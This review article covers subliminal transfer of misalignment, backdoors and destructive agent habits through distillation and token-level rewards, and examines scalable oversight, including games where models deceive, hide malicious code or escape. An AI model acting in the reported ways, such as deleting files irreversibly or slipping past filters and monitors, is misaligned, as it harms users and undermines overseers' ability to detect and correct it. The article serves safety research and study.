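| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

The reward that Thinking Machines calls "unhackable" gave no protection against this.

### Filtering the student's text

Askin and colleagues tested whether the student became misaligned because it occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher rewarded it until it became common. Before every update, they used Gemini-2.5-Flash to check each of the student's responses and discard any that looked misaligned or incoherent. The filter kept 80% to 85% of responses. After three passes through the prompts, the misalignment rates with and without the filter differed by less than one percentage point, at 39.6% and 39.3% for Llama, 37.6% and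 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

The filter used the same judge as the final test, with a stricter threshold, so it should have caught nearly every response that would have been scored as misaligned in the test. The student must therefore have learned the misalignment from responses that looked acceptable. Reading a student's training responses can reveal repetition or nonsense, but it would not have revealed the source of this misalignment.

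### Restoring a misaligned student

A misaligned student can also inherit aligned behavior from its teacher. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with the original chat model as the teacher. All three training methods, including on-policy distillation, reduced the students' misalignment to near the original model's level. In one comparison, the share of misaligned answers from Qwen students fell from 70.1% to 0.6%.

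With full-distribution matching, the training text could even be harmful. Llama students trained on 800 of the very responses that had misaligned them in the first place, but with the original model's probabilities as the target. Their misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. (That is below the 6.7% reported for the original model on a slightly different set of prompts, so small differences between these experiments mean little.)

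The student picked up almost all of the teacher's good behaviour but only part of its bad behaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had already received extensive safety training. For a developer, this experiment is better evidence than the Thinking Machines one that a saved copy of a model can repair later damage, because it measures harmful answers rather than the ability to follow instructions.

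### Does the teacher set the direction and the data the amount?

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the training data act as a gate that controls how much gets through. Their clearest evidence comes from pairing a teacher with text written by a model that had learned a different kind of misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen3-14B students on four kinds of test prompt:

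| Teacher misaligned on | Text from a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

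The pattern depended far more on the teacher than on the text. In another test, Llama students were trained to match the probabilities that a misaligned teacher gave to the correct reference solutions of 2,000 mathematics problems. Although the teacher had written none of these solutions, the students' misalignment rate rose to 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the training text was the teacher's own solutions to the same problems.

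The division between direction and amount is only roughly right. The teacher clearly affects the amount too, since students of the sports-summary teacher were much less misaligned overall. The text can also change the pattern somewhat. When a Llama teacher was misaligned on finance critique, its student gave misaligned critiques 65.5% of the time after training on text from a model with the same fault, and 54.2% of the time after training on text from a model misaligned on medical advice.

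All of these swaps used full-distribution matching. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so only the prompts can vary. The evidence for a gate there is the difference between 67.2% with varied prompts and 24.5% with mathematics prompts, even though the mathematics runs had more than twice as many updates. Askin and colleagues think that mathematics contains fewer divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Where harmful training has not changed the teacher's probabilities, the log-ratio starts at zero and the student has nothing to learn. But restricting the prompts to mathematics is not a safeguard, because a developer who distilled only mathematical skill from one of these teachers would still get a student that misbehaved almost four times as often as before.

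### Why a shared starting point matters

In all of these experiments, teacher and student began as the same model and so were the same size. Researchers have mostly found subliminal learning when the two models start out the same. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. If both models start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The theorem covers imitation of the teacher's output and doesn't directly cover grading by the teacher.

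*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes more specifically that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour in a particular way. The vector slightly changes the teacher's output even in text unrelated to that behaviour, and the student acquires the vector by learning to reproduce those changes. The same direction need not have the same meaning in a model with different internal representations.

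That work found subliminal transfer with low-rank training, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, but not with training that adjusts the whole network. Askin and colleagues also used low-rank training. Developers who train all of a student's parameters may therefore see less transfer, or none.

Even when teacher and student share a starting point, how much the student inherits varies. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests in small steps and fine-tuned students on its replies to harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-7B students inherited 61% of the teacher's loss of safety and Llama-2-7B students 32%. The Llama students hardly changed until the damage to their teacher was severe. For example, when the teacher complied with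 45% of harmful requests, its student complied with 5%.

A single score for a whole response can also transfer a trait, but only weakly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and the student trained on those scores with GRPO. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences moved reliably towards the judge's animal. The shifts typically changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by a few percent, and they seldom altered the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

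### Larger teachers and other families

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) had a large model grade the tokens of a smaller one with a different base model, which is the arrangement that matters most for supervision. They used 22 short scenarios to create two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and one less willing. Neither version differed significantly from the original on tests of knowledge or in how often it refused harmful requests.

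The students, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, wrote their own answers to 6,943 ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, and a teacher scored the tokens. Granite divides text differently from Qwen, so Tang and Yen scored it with the chunk alignment developed by Niu and colleagues. They then tested the students on ManagerBench, where a model in charge of an operation has to choose between its goal and the safety of people. In one scenario, faster delivery routes halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table shows how often each student avoided the harm, averaged over three training runs:

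| Student | Before training (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Original Qwen3-32B as teacher (%) | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

Students trained by the harm-accepting teacher and those trained by the harm-avoiding teacher differed by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, and the difference was statistically significant in every run. A trait can therefore pass from a larger model to a smaller one through token scores alone, even across model families. The harm-accepting teacher accounts for most of the difference. Granite became more careful under all three teachers, so the harm-accepting teacher only reduced its improvement.

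The effect was much weaker than in Askin and colleagues' experiments. The two teachers differed by 31 points on the same test, so the graded students picked up roughly a quarter of the difference. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' written answers picked up more, ending 23.2 and 19.6 points apart. However, the grading runs used a tenth of the learning rate, and Tang and Yen did not tune them, so the method may not be the only reason.

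*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation can also pass a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, from larger to smaller models of the same family, while results on ordinary safety tests improve. These changes come from the teacher, whereas sequence-level training caused the over-refusal. Neither study tested whether the broad misalignment that Askin and colleagues observed would pass from a much larger teacher.

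Useful traits can also pass between models with different pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a teacher with safety built into its pretraining and a student with standard pretraining, both with 1.7 billion parameters. On-policy distillation made the student harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Distillation on text the teacher had written worked less well, and in some cases left the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

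### Agents that learn to delete

The stakes are higher when models act as well as write. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports, and discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "remove". Students fine-tuned on the remaining plans. In the test, the tasks were ambiguous (handling a suspicious file, for instance), and the student could either do something irreversible or choose a milder option:

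| Teacher and student | Destructive first choice before training (%) | After training, average (%) | Individual runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Llama 8B | 1.2 | 35.5 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 3B | 3.6 | 16.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 |
| Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | 16.2 | 25.5 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 |

Part of this increase is unrelated to the teacher's habit. An 8-billion-parameter student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also rose, by about 15 points to 16.4%, because the plans taught it to act at once instead of investigating. The smaller Llama student and the Qwen student each rose by less than that, so their results are weak evidence that the habit transfers across model sizes or families.

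A second test separates the two causes better, because agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The 8-billion-parameter student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% before training and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions instead. The 3-billion-parameter student's rate rose from 25.0% to 40.9%. The students learned from the teacher's text, so these results don't show whether token scores would pass on the same habit.

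### Finding a trait that nobody is looking for

Filters did not stop the transfer in agents either. Dang and colleagues added a language model that checked each plan for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students' average rate of destructive choices did not fall.

Another approach is to leave the tokens that reveal the teacher's trait out of training. When Tang and Yen excluded divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of positions, the gap between students trained on the two teachers' text shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions had no such effect. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for on-policy distillation. A small model learned its teacher's preference for bears from the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and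 ignoring all animal names sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

Later safety training helps but may not erase the difference. After DPO on general safety preferences, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original teacher. Standard tests can also miss the problem. In Tang and Yen's experiments, students of different teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests, although they made different decisions on ManagerBench.

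Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. The suspect teacher writes several datasets on unrelated tasks, and a copy of the same base model trains on each. Skills should change the parameters by different amounts in different datasets, while a hidden trait should change them by nearly the same amount every time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the parameters and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

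$$\hat u \;\propto\; S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

In an invented example with four datasets, the changes along a trait's direction are 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and those along a skill's direction are 9, 9, 1 and 1. The skill has a larger average than the trait (5 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (16 versus 0.01). Dividing average by variance gives about 0.3 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B tested this with hidden preferences for animals and ten kinds of task. Removing the estimated direction from a student's update suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. Pushing the student far along the direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to an investigator.

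The method always returns some direction, so a person has to work out whether it represents a harmful trait, a harmless one or a common skill. It also assumes the trait shows up equally in all the datasets, which may not hold for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, with students that learned from the teacher's text. On-policy distillation on different sets of prompts would also produce parameter changes to compare, but their experiments don't show whether a trait learned from token scores would be as consistent across those changes.

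## What this contributes to scalable oversight

Every kind of training described so far needs a judge, and for some tasks no human judge is good enough. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot take in all the relevant information, and the results may take years to appear. Developers therefore tend to train on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that usually correlates with what they want. A model trained hard on user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators.

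### From people to a large model to small ones

Token-level rewards suggest a chain of supervision. People align one large model as carefully as they can, and its token probabilities then train many smaller models. Each link has its own checks:

| Link | What the check covers | Who or what does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| People align the large model | Whole responses and test results | People, often with help from AI |
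| The large model scores tokens | Usually nothing; sometimes how well the scores rank whole responses | The developer's software |
| The scores train the small model | The finished model's answers | Programs and judge models, sometimes people |

The middle link has the weakest check. Results with the Q-RM reward models and the reasoning teachers from DeepSeek showed that a model can rank whole responses well and still be a poor teacher. The check on the last link can also fail, because students of different teachers may perform similarly on standard safety tests and still make different decisions.

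The chain's main advantage is that people do the careful work once, and a large model can then repeat their judgements for as many students as a developer wants. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers using distillation, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning, to remove misalignment or perhaps detect it. It notes that the saving is largest when the student is the base model from which the teacher came. Unfortunately, misalignment has also passed most strongly from teacher to student when the two share a starting point.

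The chain does not help people align the large model. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gives two reasons why training on human evaluations may fail. The consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a model that behaved well in training could later do harm too quickly for people to correct it. If reviewers miss a flaw in the large model, its students may all inherit it. Comparing the students would then not reveal the flaw, because they would agree.

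### Amplification: a slower system teaches a faster one

Christiano and colleagues propose a way to build up a trustworthy judge gradually. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats a cycle:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into simpler ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the simpler questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
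4. The model trains to give that answer directly, without the person or the copies.

The first three steps are amplification, which makes a slow but more capable system out of a fast model. The last step is distillation. If $H$ is the person and $X_n$ the model after $n$ rounds, then

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big)$$

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives an example. A weak model cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it can give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, which is 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for both numbers can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble. After distillation, the model could give this answer directly, and the person could use it as one step towards answering a harder question.

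Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the cycle with the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A fast network suggests moves, a search of 1,600 steps uses the suggestions to find a better move, and the network trains to predict the search's choice. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The rules of Go determine who won, which gives this process an external check. In iterated amplification, the only guide to what counts as a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines answers.

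Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Models trained this way learned almost as fast as models trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice the computation. The method needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

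Some tasks may be hard to split into parts. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano imagines people who don't know calculus writing a textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. Nobody could understand the theory in a day, so many people would each have to understand a fragment of it. Christiano calls this a hard problem and offers no solution.

Each round of the cycle also has to preserve the model's alignment. Christiano suggests that letting a nearly aligned model think for longer might make it smarter and better aligned. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay calls distillation the hardest part to make safe. The experiments on inherited traits support that worry, because training on a teacher's probabilities can pass on its faults along with its skills.

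### Self-distillation with a worked solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use a token-level method that resembles one round of this cycle. In on-policy self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher gets extra information. The student sees only a problem and writes a response. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the problem, a worked solution and the student's response, and computes its probability for each of the student's tokens. In the sampled-token version, the reward is

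$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y^*, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $y^*$ is the worked solution and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. At the first update, the two models are identical, so the reward measures only what reading the solution changes. Suppose a student gives a wrong plus sign a probability of 0.40, and the same model gives it 0.03 after reading the solution. The student then receives −2.59 for writing it.

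The worked solution does the job that the person and the copies do in iterated amplification, and training on the token probabilities is the distillation. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used forward KL over the whole vocabulary rather than sampled tokens. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2025 contest from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament:

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best result |
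|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Selecting the best result by test score inflates the scores of both methods. At its fixed stopping point, self-distillation clearly beat GRPO's best result only for the smallest model. The reduction in computation is more convincing, since self-distillation used one 1,024-token response per problem and GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions made all three models worse, so in these experiments the solutions were more useful to a judge than as text to copy.

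Self-distillation leaves out much of Christiano's scheme. The teacher stays frozen at the starting version, which made training more stable, so there is only one round. The teacher also needs to be given the solution, which nobody can supply for tasks beyond human judgement. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions a variant that replaces the solution with the majority vote among a model's own attempts. That is closer to Christiano's use of copies, but copies of one model may make the same mistake. Finally, the teacher grades without first writing or reasoning, although *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence that finding an error can require explicit reasoning.

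### Does the extra information improve the judge?

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested each stage of self-distillation separately. They took mathematics problems that a model had failed 12 times out of 12, and unfinished solutions that already contained an error, and let the teacher continue with and without the worked solution. They also compared two ways of choosing how to continue after an error, by the student's probabilities or by those of a teacher that had read the solution. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

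| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, without the solution | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Hard problems, with the solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recovery from an error, without the solution | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recovery from an error, with the solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Continuation chosen by the student | 57.4 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Continuation chosen by the informed teacher | 63.1 | 74.3 | 79.3 |

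The solution made the teacher much better at solving problems, although a third of the confirmed improvements on hard problems closely reproduced the text it had read. It improved the teacher's judgement much less. The informed teacher's choice of continuation was reliably better only for the smallest model. When Qiu and Agarwal asked the informed teacher directly whether an unfinished solution was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of those with an error. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the teacher flagged fewer with the solution than without it.

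More generally, amplification that helps a model produce a better answer does not necessarily help it find the errors in someone else's. A teacher that has the solution can reach the correct answer after almost any wrong step, so it may give that step little weight.

The training results also cast doubt on the value of showing the teacher the solution. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher in thinking mode graded students in non-thinking mode. There, students whose teacher saw only the problem outscored those whose teacher also saw the solution by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion, with no clear difference at 1.7 billion. Using a slower mode to teach a faster one resembles amplification, but the student was learning to do in non-thinking mode what the model could already do in thinking mode. The result is therefore not evidence that a model can improve itself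 beyond its existing ability.

Extra information can even do harm. In *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained only to follow instructions. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports evidence that it can suppress checking and self-correction. A teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to check its results, so it assigns such checks a low probability. The student then learns to skip them, even though it doesn't have the solution. *DOPD* (2026) tested giving extra information to only the teacher or only the student. Both setups produced small early gains, followed by worse performance and less varied text.

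### Three directions of supervision

A large model grading a small one, a small model grading a large one and an assisted model grading itself unassisted address different parts of the oversight problem:

| Direction | What it assumes | What it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Large over small | People have already aligned the large model, and its judgement suits the student's text | The cost of supervising many models in detail |
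| Small over large | The small model understands enough of the student's text, and the student does not simply learn its errors | The lack of any stronger judge for the most capable model |
| Assisted over unassisted | The assistance improves judgement, and the student can use what it learns without that assistance | Tasks slightly beyond what the present judge can evaluate |

The evidence is strongest for large models supervising small ones, but this is the easiest part of the problem. It extends supervision to more models, which need not be more capable than the one people have already aligned. The other two directions are attempts to supervise systems more capable than any existing trusted model.

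Small teachers have succeeded most clearly on tasks where a program could check the answers, and less clearly on preferences. Le and colleagues note that weak supervision may cover only a few kinds of behaviour, while a reward model in use has to judge many more. Assisted supervision has the most ambitious aim, because each round could in principle produce a better judge for the next. So far, results from self-distillation support only a single round, on problems that somebody has already solved.

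A judge larger than the student may still be unable to evaluate the student's output. LessWrong's page on *informed oversight* gives an example based on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the function turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, and the user wants only outputs whose input began with 111. Given $y$ alone, even a judge much smarter than the student cannot tell whether the input began with 111.

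The page suggests letting the judge see how the student arrived at its answer. If the student's reasoning includes $x$, the judge can compute the function and compare. Token-level grading partly does this, because the teacher reads all the reasoning the student writes down. But the teacher does not see computation that the student leaves out of the text, and a teacher that only assigns probabilities in a single pass is unlikely to do the calculation needed to check the answer.

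### Is a finer signal easier to oversee?

Token scores can show a reviewer where to look. In the algebra example, the wrong plus sign stands out with a score of −3.00, so a person could check that token without rereading the whole solution. For a long response, a developer could rank the tokens by the teacher's scores and have people inspect only the passages containing the lowest-scoring tokens.

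A detailed signal can also reward the way a student reaches an answer. A program that checks only the final number gives full reward to a student that reached it by a faulty argument. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Lightman and colleagues that feedback on each step of a mathematical argument worked significantly better than feedback on the outcome alone. This is good evidence for detailed feedback, but steps differ from tokens because a person can say whether a step is correct, while a single word or plus sign is often neither true nor false on its own.

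Nobody can check all the scores. Qiu and Agarwal's small training runs produced about 3.3 million positions to grade, from 3,200 responses of up to 1,024 tokens each. At ten seconds per position, one person would need four and a half years of full-time work. People could inspect a random sample instead. If 300 sampled scores were all sound, the true share of bad scores would probably be below 1%. But sampling works only if a reviewer can recognise a bad score, and traits can pass to a student model through thousands of scores on harmless words, even when no single score looks wrong.

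A score also comes without a reason, and the teacher may give a word a low score because it is false, because it is unusual or because the teacher would have phrased the sentence differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student could differ more on words typical of a reasoning style than on numbers and operators, so a reviewer who looked only at the largest differences would have found many that reflected style. Without a limit, these words dominated training and performance collapsed in one test, so the method caps how much any single vocabulary entry can contribute.

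One possible remedy, which *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* proposes, is to give the teacher a written critique of the student's response before it assigns its probabilities. People could read a sample of the critiques and judge whether the objections made sense. They would still have to test whether the scores followed from the critiques, because a model can receive a sound objection and penalise something else.

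The most serious objection is that the teacher may be confidently wrong. A consistent bias pushes the student in the same direction every time the same kind of token appears. Token-level training is also fast, which is otherwise an advantage but here leaves less time to notice the problem.

Scoring each token seems to pass on more of a judge's faults than scoring each response. Misalignment passed strongly through token scores, while a preference for a particular animal passed only weakly through one score per response. The two experiments used different models, traits and kinds of judge, so the comparison is loose, but it gives developers a reason to test a judge more strictly when it will grade every token.

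### How the gap between judge and student matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer is rated $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

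$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points above its opponent in the game wins 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. Engels and colleagues related these ratings to each model's general ability. In the debate game, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. When models hid malicious behaviour in code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

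They also analysed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This puts numbers on the hope behind iterated amplification. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final model is 900 points more capable than the first trusted one, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. By their formula, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. Five smaller steps raise this to 65%, because each overseer faces an opponent only slightly more capable than itself. With twenty steps it falls to 45%, because there are more chances to fail.

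The estimates for the real games are less favourable. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of Mafia (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), 10.0% of the code tests and 9.4% of simulated escapes from an AI company. The debate result is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The exact percentages are weak evidence about actual systems, because researchers told the models to deceive and the games were much simpler than real supervision, but they do show that the result depends heavily on the task.

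When a large model supervises a smaller one, the overseer is the more capable of the two, which may partly explain why this works well in practice. But these calculations assume the overseer is loyal and test only whether it is skilled enough. Engels and colleagues also multiply the steps' success probabilities as if the steps were independent, and warn that real steps may not be. Token-level training would make them less independent, because an overseer trained on its predecessor's probabilities is likely to share some of its blind spots and may approve the next model for the same mistaken reasons.
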